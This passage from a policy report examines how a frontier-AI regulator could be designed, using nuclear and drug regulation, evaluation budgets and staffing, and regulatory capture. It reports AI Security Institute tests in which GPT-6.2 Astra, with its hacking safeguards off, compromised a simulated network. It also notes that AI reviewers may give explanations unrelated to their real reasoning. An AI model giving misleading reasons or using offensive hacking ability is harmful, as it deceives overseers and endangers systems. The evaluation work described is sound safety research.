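Critics charge that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept the country safe from nuclear accidents by making it impossible to build nuclear plants. The timing seems to support them. Utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 and four in 1975, the NRC's first year. They later canceled every order they had placed after 1973 and did not finish a newly licensed project until 2023, when Vogtle's third reactor in Georgia entered service.

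The oil crisis is a rival explanation for the collapse in orders. Growth in electricity demand, which had been about 7% a year, slowed sharply after 1973, just as higher interest rates made long projects more expensive. Costs were also rising before the NRC existed, so an insulated agency did not start the increase. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, who favour nuclear power, found in 2016 that construction costs, excluding interest, roughly tripled between the reactors that utilities began in 1967 and those they began in 1972. Regulation may still explain part of the increase, because some of that spending took place after 1975 and the Atomic Energy Commission had already been tightening its rules.

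Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues broke down nuclear plant construction costs in 2020. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from soft costs, such as engineering and supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of that. At recent projects, workers were up to thirteen times less productive than the industry had expected. Rules can also raise soft costs, because crews have to wait for new drawings when requirements change partway through construction. Regulation therefore contributed to the rise in costs, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused most of it.

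The two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant cost about $35 billion, against an early estimate of $14 billion, and were finished seven years late. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule on aircraft crashes forced the designer, Westinghouse, to change the outer building. But most of the delay came after the commission had licensed the reactors, as contractors struggled with an unfinished design and badly made parts, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017.

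Licensing alone can be expensive for a small company. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its design and application for the NRC, which finished its technical review in 2020. The NRC approved the design, but the company's first customer, a group of utilities in Utah and nearby states, cancelled its project in November 2023 after the expected price of power rose from $58 to $89 a megawatt-hour.

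Congress responded to the complaints with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which the Senate passed by 88 votes to 2. The act cut fees for applicants with advanced designs, set faster timetables for some licences and required the NRC to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. President Trump's order of May 2025 went further by setting the eighteen-month deadline for new reactors and directing the commission to cut staff and reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk. It also set a national goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner.

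Congress changed the commission's mandate in public and left the commission to apply it, whereas the President told the commission which scientific assumption to re-examine and gave it a construction target. The President's two instructions together come close to reuniting the regulator with the promoter. It will be years before anyone can tell whether either reform affected safety, and the accident record may never show it, for the reason given above.

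### Drugs that arrived late and drugs that did harm

The FDA has never had legal independence, so its record is evidence about strict licensing rather than independence. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, published the most influential estimate of what such licensing costs consumers in 1973. Companies introduced about 40 genuinely new drugs a year in the decade before the 1962 law that required proof of effectiveness, and about 16 a year afterward. Peltzman used the size of the market to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and attributed the whole drop to the law. After subtracting what patients saved by not buying ineffective drugs, he concluded that the law harmed consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on their medicines.

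Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and also fell in countries without such a law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain in 1978 to test this. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain. If the American decline would otherwise have matched Britain's, the American rules roughly halved the number of new drugs per research dollar, a large drop but smaller than Peltzman's method implied.

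Peltzman also had to guess what ineffective drugs cost patients. When the FDA later reviewed about 3,400 products it had allowed on the market under its older rules, between 1938 and 1962, it found more than 1,000 of them ineffective.

The heart drug practolol shows why lives lost to delay are hard to count. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated in the 1970s that practolol, which British doctors were already prescribing, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Doctors then found that it damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in 1975. Other drugs of the same class did save many lives after heart attacks, so an agency that waited protected patients from practolol but also delayed drugs that would have saved lives.

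More staff can reduce delay without lowering the standard of proof. From 1992, fees from drug companies let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even when they attributed every drug later withdrawn as unsafe to the faster reviews, they estimated a loss of about 56,000 years of life.

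Two episodes in 2020 come closer to testing the FDA's independence from politics. In March the agency allowed emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, against covid-19 after Trump had promoted it. It withdrew permission in June because the drug did not work. In the autumn the White House held up an FDA standard that would have kept any vaccine from being authorised before the November election. The agency published the standard anyway in October, in papers for its outside advisers, and the vaccine makers followed it. The same commissioner led the FDA in both episodes, and the President could have dismissed him each time. By autumn, however, the agency's scientists and the companies had publicly committed to the stricter standard, which made it harder for the White House to overrule them.

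### How strict an approval test should be

A drug regulator can approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. With a trial of a given size, making one error rarer makes the other more common. Regulators traditionally limit the chance of approving a useless drug to 2.5% for every disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the limit that would do the least total harm for each disease, using American health statistics to measure severity. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, it was 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it was 1.2%, stricter than the traditional limit.

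A simplified version of the pancreatic cancer case shows where such numbers come from. Suppose a trial gives each drug a score that depends partly on luck. Useless drugs score 0 on average and working drugs score 2.8, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Under the usual rule, the agency approves any drug that scores above 1.96, so it approves 2.5% of useless drugs and rejects 20% of working ones.

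Let r be the harm from approving a useless drug divided by the harm from rejecting a working one. If half of all candidate drugs work, the pass mark that does the least harm is

1.4 + ln(r)/2.8

where ln is the natural logarithm. A useless drug for pancreatic cancer gives patients side effects, but they were likely to die soon in any case. Rejecting a working drug takes away their only chance. Suppose rejecting it is ten times as bad, so that r is 0.1. The pass mark falls to 0.58, which a useless drug beats about 28% of the time. For a mild disease, where the side effects may be worse than the illness, suppose the ratio is reversed. The pass mark rises to 2.22, which a useless drug beats 1.3% of the time.

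The table covers 200 candidate drugs, half of which work. The less harmful error counts as one unit of harm and the more harmful one as ten.

| Chance of approving a useless drug | Useless drugs approved | Working drugs rejected | Harm, deadly disease | Harm, mild disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 28 | 1.3 | 41 | 283 |
| 2.5% (the usual rule) | 2.5 | 20 | 203 | 45 |
| 1.3% | 1.3 | 28 | 283 | 41 |

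The usual rule is close to ideal for the mild disease and does five times as much harm as necessary for the deadly one. In this example, it would be exactly right for a disease where approving a useless drug was about five times as bad as rejecting a good one. The ten-to-one ratio is an illustration. The published calculation also lets the size of the trial vary and counts harm to the patients in it.

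The FDA is more flexible than a fixed 2.5% error rate suggests. It has approved many cancer drugs on early signs such as shrinking tumours, on condition that companies run further trials. In January 2026 it issued guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that the guidance's first method for designing these trials still sets them to the traditional error rate.

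### Who gets blamed

Regulators get more blame for a visible disaster than for delay. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a libertarian commentary, uses the term "invisible graveyard" for the patients who die waiting for a good drug. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug.

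Schmidt was describing pressure from elected politicians, and politicians show the same bias toward caution when they decide for themselves, so insulation is not its cause. Germany's government closed eight reactors within months of the 2011 Fukushima accident and later shut the rest. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the coal and gas plants that replaced them caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year through air pollution. Such deaths are hard to trace to individual victims.

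The bias weakens when the people harmed by delay can make themselves seen. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and by 1992 the agency had formal rules for approving drugs for deadly diseases on early evidence. An AI regulator would probably hear less from the people harmed by its delays. Patients with a fatal illness know they need a drug, but someone whose disease a future AI model might help cure does not know that a regulator's refusal affects them.

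### Caution when the harm could be catastrophic

The same calculation works for an AI model if "useless drug" becomes "dangerous model" and a high score means that the model looks safe. Suppose releasing a dangerous model is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a safe one, and half the models that developers submit are dangerous. The best pass mark is then 3.87. A dangerous model would pass about once in 18,000 tries, but 86% of safe models would fail. This regulator would look absurdly cautious to an outsider, even though it would be doing the least possible harm with the test it had.

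Two changes would let the regulator approve many more models. The first is a more accurate test. If evaluators collected four times as much independent evidence, the average gap between safe and dangerous models would double, and the share of safe models the regulator wrongly blocked would fall from 86% to 6%. Dangerous models would get through even less often. Money spent on better tests is therefore worth much more when the stakes are high, and better tests are a better response to complaints about delay than a lower pass mark.

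A regulator also needs a realistic view of how common dangerous models are. If only one submitted model in a hundred is dangerous, a 1,000-to-1 difference in harm gives almost the same pass mark as the mild disease in the table, and the regulator should accept a 1.3% chance of passing a dangerous model. An official who focuses on the catastrophe and ignores its probability will block far too many models. Caution should be proportional to the harm multiplied by its probability, and people disagree about both numbers for AI.

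The formula also assumes that refusal removes the danger, but when Germany closed its reactors, it burned more coal. Similarly, a government that blocks a careful developer's model may leave its citizens exposed to a similar model from a careless developer abroad, so refusal would add less safety than the formula assumes. The formula also treats wrongly blocking a model as a modest loss. That is reasonable if the developer can correct its evidence and reapply within a month, but not if each application takes years, as NuScale's did.

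### Which results carry over to AI

Central banks are the best evidence for insulating agencies from politics, but few regulators have a goal so widely agreed on and so easy to measure. A narrow ban, such as one on models that help beginners make a virus, could come close to having such a goal. People do not agree on how many jobs or how much privacy to give up for a useful product, and nothing in the record of the Fed, the NRC or the FDA suggests that insulated officials decide such questions better than elected ones.

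If a central bank law takes a decade to have its full effect, a new AI agency may be too young to have much credibility when the hardest decisions arrive. It would have to rely on the credibility of others, perhaps scientists with reputations to lose, as the European drug committees did. The experience of central banks also suggests that a President who wanted a compliant agency would get one more easily by choosing its head than by changing its statute. Much of the burden of protecting the agency's independence would therefore fall on the Senate when it confirms appointees.

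The nuclear and drug records show the value of requiring companies to produce evidence before approval. They also show the problems that arise when an agency has too few reviewers or applies one standard to every level of danger. These lessons apply equally to a regulator inside the Commerce Department and to one outside it. The FDA was under full presidential control when it kept thalidomide off the American market, so that success is not evidence for independence. The cost of Vogtle does not prove that independent agencies stifle an industry either, because nuclear construction costs were already rising under the Atomic Energy Commission, which was supposed to promote nuclear power.

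## Whether an agency could know enough and act fast enough

The FDA can check a drug company's claims because its own statisticians can redo the company's analysis. An AI agency would need staff who could do the same for a product that changes every few months. Most people with those skills work for the companies the agency would regulate.

### What a reviewer has to find out

An agency judging a frontier model has to know what the model can do when a skilled person tries to get the most out of it, and whether the safeguards stop other users from doing the same. It also has to know how the model behaves without supervision, and how the developer uses and protects it before release. Some of the facts it needs come from outside the company, such as which criminal groups could exploit the model and how soon a rival will offer one just as capable.

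IFP, a Washington think tank that studies innovation policy, points out that a model's test results depend on scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools and lets it work through a task in steps. To measure what a model can do, evaluators therefore have to try many setups to find the best one. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's working to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

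Developers know the most about their own models, because they see the training, the early versions and the internal use. Private evaluators know some of this. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cooperation, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real systems, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

Governments have some knowledge and equipment that companies don't. The Institute for Security and Technology lists classified intelligence, expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computers. It adds that the American government lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and the developers' talent. Agencies also have no working arrangement for sharing secrets with the people who test models. If officials cannot tell an engineer which detail of a weapon a model must never reveal,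 the engineer cannot write a test for it.

Some of the questions have no reliable answer yet. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a developer is losing control of a model, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Britain's AI Security Institute said in late November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Even an agency with an unlimited budget would lack these answers, so hiring more staff would solve only part of the problem.

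### People, money and access

CAISI had about $15 million to spend in fiscal 2026, by IFP's count. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was one year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and that carrying out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan would cost $84 million. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, but prepared that request before Anthropic announced Mythos. FedScoop reported that Jay Obernolte offered an amendment in July 2026 to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could say exactly what CAISI would need.

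IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee, the top of the normal federal pay scale in Washington. With benefits and overheads, each one costs about $350,000. CAISI's 2026 budget would pay for about 43 such people, with nothing left for computing. Mark Thomas, whose design for a supervised private body relies partly on better pay, puts the market rate at about $1 million a year. On those figures, an engineer who left a developer for CAISI would give up roughly $800,000 a year.

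British experience suggests that the pay gap is a smaller obstacle than it looks. Most of the AI Security Institute's salary offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, plus a generous pension contribution. At $1.30 to the pound, the top of that range is about $190,000, close to the American limit. Yet the institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In October 2026 the government gave it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

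Some good people will evidently work for a fifth of the market rate if the employer has money for research and seems likely to last. CAISI has had less research money and has seemed less likely to last. Two of its senior figures, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, left around the middle of 2026, though pay may have had nothing to do with it. The June draft of the federal frontier legislation would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and let it pay technical experts above the normal scale. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which gave the work to a new office, included neither provision.

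The European Commission planned in 2024 to staff its AI Office with about 140 people. Only some of the staff work on the safety of frontier models, because the Office also promotes European AI and helps enforce the rest of the AI Act. The Office hired many of its first technical specialists on fixed-term contracts, starting at roughly €4,000 a month before allowances.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
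|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $15 million in fiscal 2026; $27 million requested for 2027 | Additional £120 million announced in October 2026 | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | About 43 at most on IFP's costs | More than 100 technical staff | About 140 planned in 2024, for all its work |
| Technical pay | Normal ceiling of $195,200 | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 | Commission pay scales |
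| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | Legal power to demand documents and test models |

The AI Office has the strongest legal right to see a model, but the British institute has probably had the best access in practice. According to proceedings reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have both Mythos and Fable before release. In the United States, the agency that defends critical infrastructure from hackers still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, according to IFP.

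A company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it after an unwelcome finding, and the tester has no say over what happens next. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained in the House of Commons that pre-release analysis had not stopped xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain should reconsider its voluntary approach. The minister replied that existing law already covered many of those images.

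A government can also stop its own experts from publishing. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent to two White House officials on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its test findings. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that month. If officials publish only their findings on foreign models, Americans cannot use that work to judge the models they use most.

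### An outside check on a company's rating

A test that the British institute ran in November 2026 shows what public experts can do when they have staff and access. OpenAI rates its own models for hacking ability. Its highest rating, "Critical", applies to a model that can carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal, or that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many such systems without human help. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating when it launched the model on 17 November.

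The AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute's earlier networks each contained a weak route that the designers had left for models to find. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had stronger defences and no planted route. OpenAI gave the institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and staff tested it from 10 to 13 November with its safeguards against hacking turned off.

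| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. If the model's true success rate on this network were under 78%, the chance of twelve successes in twelve runs would be below one in twenty. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating for both Astra models. It published on 1 December, two weeks after the launch.

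The result shows that a government body with no share in OpenAI's profits could test a claim in the company's own risk rating within days. It does not show that the models could break in from outside or avoid a security team looking for them. The network had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the models began roughly where an attacker would be after first gaining access.

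IFP's budget may also understate the cost of replacing tests that models quickly solve. IFP expected most tests to run for many years before needing major updates, so an agency could do most of the engineering at the start. Zero Energy took five months to build, and models solved it the first time anyone used it. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Staff can still use the network to compare speed, cost and rival developers' models, but an agency would have to keep building harder tests as well as running the old ones.

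### How many reviewers an agency would need

Suppose five developers each release eight models a year, and a team of ten spends six weeks reviewing each model. The 40 reviews would take 240 team-weeks a year, so an average of about 4.6 reviews would be under way at any time, occupying about 46 reviewers.

The Institute for Security and Technology also counts roughly five frontier developers. Eight releases a year may be high, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, then GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, a pace of about six a year. Reviews would be shorter under the June order, which allows 30 days for early government access. But the SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use as well as before release, which could double the number of reviews.

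| Assumptions | Reviews a year | Under way at once | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight releases each, six-week reviews | 40 | 4.6 | 46 |
| Six releases each, six-week reviews | 30 | 3.5 | 35 |
| Eight releases each, 30-day reviews | 40 | 3.3 | 33 |
| Eight releases each, reviewed before internal use and again before release | 80 | 9.2 | 92 |

The 46 reviewers in the first row would cost about $16 million a year at IFP's figure of $350,000 each. That is slightly more than CAISI's entire fiscal 2026 budget, which must also cover writing standards and studying foreign models.

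These figures are averages, and developers don't space their releases evenly. If releases came at random in the first example, six or more reviews would be due at once almost a third of the time, and five teams could not keep up. Eight teams would be enough about 95% of the time, but they would cost $28 million, a little more than the White House requested for all of CAISI's work in 2027.

Ten people may also be too few. The AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, or roughly 15 a year. If its 100 technical staff spent a third of their time on testing, each system took a little over two person-years, while the example allows just over one. The comparison is rough, because the institute's research is more exploratory than a routine review would be and its staff has grown, but it suggests that 46 is nearer the bottom of the plausible range than the top.

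### When the review runs late

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal framework would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether CAISI had the staff to evaluate models in time.

With 23 reviewers in the first example, the agency could finish only 20 of the 40 reviews on time. The law would allow the other 20 models to go on sale without a completed review. A developer with a model that might fail review would therefore do best to submit it when the queue was longest, and could slow the reviewers further by sending incomplete records. Congress could also weaken the review requirement without repealing it, by leaving the agency's budget unchanged as the number of models grew.

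An AI agency could deal with incomplete records by copying the FDA's completeness check. If a review ran late, the developer could offer the model to a small group of trusted customers until the reviewers finished, as OpenAI did for about two weeks with GPT-5.6. The agency would not have to choose between full release and refusal, the company would earn some money, and officials would see how the model behaved in use.

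The agency could also reduce its workload by screening models first, as Trump's June order does with its secret hacking benchmark. If a third of the 40 releases needed a full review, about 15 reviewers could handle them on average. But a screen can miss dangers it doesn't test for. For example, a hacking benchmark would not flag a model that is poor at hacking but good at explaining how to grow a virus.

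### Rules that take longer than models

Reviewers can test a new model in weeks, but the rules they apply take much longer to write. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can do had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, the institute had put the doubling time at eight months. It measures length by how long a human expert would need, and counts a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds 80% of the time.

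By the time the SAFE AI Act's main rules began, models would handle tasks about fourteen times as long if the faster pace continued, or about five times as long at the slower pace. The AI Security Institute calls such measures inexact, because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily finish others that people find hard. Still, the estimate changed so much in three months that a legislator could not have known in November 2025 what a rule would have to deal with in 2027.

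Eighteen months is not slow for rulemaking. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious hacking incidents, and four years later officials had not settled which incidents operators must report. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma", because early rules may lock in bad policies and late ones may leave people unprotected.

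Part of the delay is deliberate. An American agency must publish a draft rule, consider comments and give reasons, and these duties protect the public and the companies from arbitrary changes. An agency can revise non-binding guidance much faster, but it cannot punish a company simply for ignoring it. If Congress wrote a specific danger into the statute and let the agency update the tests for it, the legal rule would last longer than any one test, but each developer would be less sure which tests its next model had to pass.

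Overriding state law could also leave a gap in regulation, because Congress can cancel state rules on the day a bill takes effect, while federal standards and testing methods may take years to develop. California's SB 53 is already in force. If a federal law displaced it before CAISI had working standards, developers would be subject to neither SB 53 nor federal standards until CAISI finished its work.

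### Standing access and emergency powers

Evaluators who work inside a company can begin reviewing a model before it is finished. If four weeks of a six-week review took place during training, the developer would wait only two weeks at the end. The agency would still need as many reviewers, so working inside the company reduces delay more than it reduces cost.

Such access also lets reviewers follow changes to a model. After the AI Security Institute published its first tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the institute a newer version, which did better and became the first model to complete both of the simulated networks the institute was using at the time. An agency that had examined only the earlier version would have underestimated the model. The draft SAFE AI Act provides for evaluators inside the companies, which would give American officials a legal claim to the kind of access that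 Britain has by agreement.

Emergency powers can be used quickly. The SAFE AI Act's halting orders would be available almost at once, and the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic took effect within hours. But an order only gives officials time to gather evidence. Under FRONTIER's July text, a provisional order could last up to 45 days, so officials who began a six-week review on the day of the order would have three days left to decide. An agency with no spare reviewers would have to lift the order before finishing its tests or extend it on little evidence. Officials also have to learn of a danger before they can act on it.

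### Levies and pay

A levy on developers could pay for enough reviewers, though relying on the industry's money would risk biasing the agency. Eighty reviewers earning Thomas's market rate would cost $80 million a year in salaries, or $16 million for each of five developers. A company with $5 billion in revenue, the threshold for FRONTIER's strictest duties, would pay about 0.3% of it.

CAISI's staff would come under federal pay rules even if a levy funded the agency, and IFP notes that senior researchers and team leaders would need exceptions to the usual ceiling. Congress would have to exempt the agency from these rules, as it has done for several bank regulators. It could also pass the EPIC Act, which would create a foundation for companies and charities to fund fellowships and joint projects at NIST. IFP expects this money to supplement CAISI's ordinary budget, not replace it.

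### Using AI to regulate AI

The cheapest way to speed up reviews may be to give much of the work to AI systems. In the first example, each review takes 60 person-weeks. If AI systems ran the tests and read the transcripts, cutting the human work by three-quarters, about 12 people could handle all 40 reviews.

An agency that handed work to an AI system would be delegating in turn, and its officials might not understand the system's reasoning. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for limits in administrative law, the rules by which Congress and the courts supervise agencies that know more than they do. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions, and it has to be especially explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that officials should likewise give an AI system a specific task with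 clear guidance. People should make the most important choices themselves, such as what level of risk counts as critical, or closely direct any AI system that helps.

Courts often cannot tell whether an agency's technical decision was right, so they check how the agency reached it. They ask whether it considered the evidence and gave its real reasons rather than a justification invented afterwards. Caputo would have AI systems give reasons too, and take public comments into account as agencies do when they write rules. An AI system might study the evidence and propose the score at which a model needs a full review, and an accountable official would accept or reject the proposal. It might also decide how to divide limited testing hours among possible dangers, with a person approving any large shift.

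Checking reasons works less well for an AI system than for an agency. If an official lies about her reasons, investigators can find e-mails or colleagues that show the lie. An AI system may produce a fluent explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached its result. Caputo thinks researchers could eventually check an AI system's reasons better than a person's, by examining the model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning. Until those methods are reliable, a court that accepted the system's explanation would know little about how it made the decision.

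The choice of AI reviewer also matters. Suppose human reviewers miss one dangerous model in ten, and an AI reviewer also misses one in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one dangerous model in a hundred will get past both. But if the AI reviewer is closely related to the model under review, it may have the same blind spots, and its approval would add little. An agency would therefore need AI reviewers from more than one developer, or its own, and would have to test them on models with known faults.

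Requiring a human signature also limits the time saved. An AI system might produce a thousand-page review in an hour, but an official who has to understand it before signing may need a week, and one who signs without reading it has left the AI to make the decision that Caputo wants people to keep. The agency could ask for short reviews and repeat a random sample of the tests by hand. It would still need people skilled enough to notice when a review is wrong, and it already has trouble hiring them.

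## Capture by industry and gaps in accountability

An agency that depends on AI companies for staff, information and access to models may start to regulate for the companies' benefit. Critics allege such capture so often that economists and political scientists have tried to specify what evidence would prove it.

### Two tests for capture

The modern theory of capture dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it mainly for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though later writers associated it with him.

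Stigler started from the government's power to compel people, which no company has. An industry can ask the government for cash, limits on new competitors, curbs on substitute products or fixed prices. Limits on competitors are often worth more than cash, because a subsidy soon attracts new firms that share it. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, an independent commission that licensed American airlines, had not let anyone start a new major airline since Congress created it in 1938.

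Industries often win favourable rules because each company has much more at stake than each voter. Suppose a weaker safety rule would save five AI developers $50 million each and cost 300 million people an average of $1 each in extra harm. The public would lose $300 million, more than the $250 million the companies would gain. But each company would have good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone would write to Congress over a $1 loss.

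Stigler inferred a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. In the early 1930s, American states set lower truck weight limits where railways carried freight over shorter distances and so competed more directly with trucks. Stigler took this as evidence of the railways' influence. But states with more farm trucks or better roads allowed heavier vehicles, so the railways were not the only influence.

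A later assessment in ProMarket concluded that Stigler claimed too much. His method is also logically weak because every regulation leaves somebody better off, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore ask investigators to define the public interest in a way that evidence could contradict, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. Investigators must also show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, later suggested in ProMarket that the purposes Congress writes into statutes could be used to measure the public interest.

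Carpenter and Moss object that a letter scholars have long quoted as proof of capture shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney, who soon became Attorney General, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would side with the railways more often as it got older.

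Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or the agency replaced. They suspect that strong capture is much rarer.

In Stigler's theory, companies seek rules that keep out rivals. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for the opposite case, in which companies get a regulator to weaken its rules or stop enforcing them. Their examples include two federal banking regulators that overrode state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s. Corrosive capture is the more immediate danger for frontier AI in the United States, where developers have few binding federal rules to use against competitors.

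### Money, jobs, information and outlook

Money is the most familiar source of influence. Companies give to campaigns, pay lobbyists and sometimes fund the regulator. They can also use money as a threat, by paying for advertisements against a legislator or suing an agency that has too few lawyers. Even an official who wants to serve the public may then decide that a strict rule isn't worth the trouble.

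Officials may go easy on a company they hope to work for. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Hiring from industry can also bias an agency in industry's favor, though former employees know where companies hide problems.

An agency that gets most of its facts from the companies it regulates can reach the wrong conclusion in good faith. A developer might report every safety test it ran and never mention a test it decided not to run. This can mislead even an official who has no interest in an industry job or a donation.

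Officials who spend their days with industry specialists may adopt the specialists' assumptions, such as the belief that delay is the worst thing a regulator can cause. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture. It is hard to prove because the officials may not notice it. Carpenter and Moss count it as capture only if companies set out to shape officials' views and the public loses as a result.

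### A reactor, an aircraft and a fee

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by the utility TEPCO, and three reactors melted down. The plant's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Parliament appointed a ten-member commission of inquiry, which held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

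beSpacific's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* quotes the commission's July 2012 finding that the accident resulted from "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO". The commission described the relationship between regulator and utility as regulatory capture. Both the regulator and the utility had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. Japanese regulators had earlier told operators that they need not plan for a long loss of power, then asked the operators to write the justification. The utilities' trade association had lobbied against stricter rules.

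These findings meet Carpenter and Moss's test. The regulators had a duty to protect the public but let their rules fall behind a known danger, partly because the utilities pressed them to. But press accounts drew different conclusions from the inquiry. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* emphasised that the commission blamed Japanese culture and singled out no organisation, while Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators* emphasised the people in charge. If shared habits alone explained the failure, nobody would have intended it and it would not count as capture, so the case for capture depends heavily on the evidence of lobbying.

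Aviation is especially relevant to AI because Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some of this certification on its behalf. Under a system it adopted in 2005, manufacturers choose these employees, who report to company managers.

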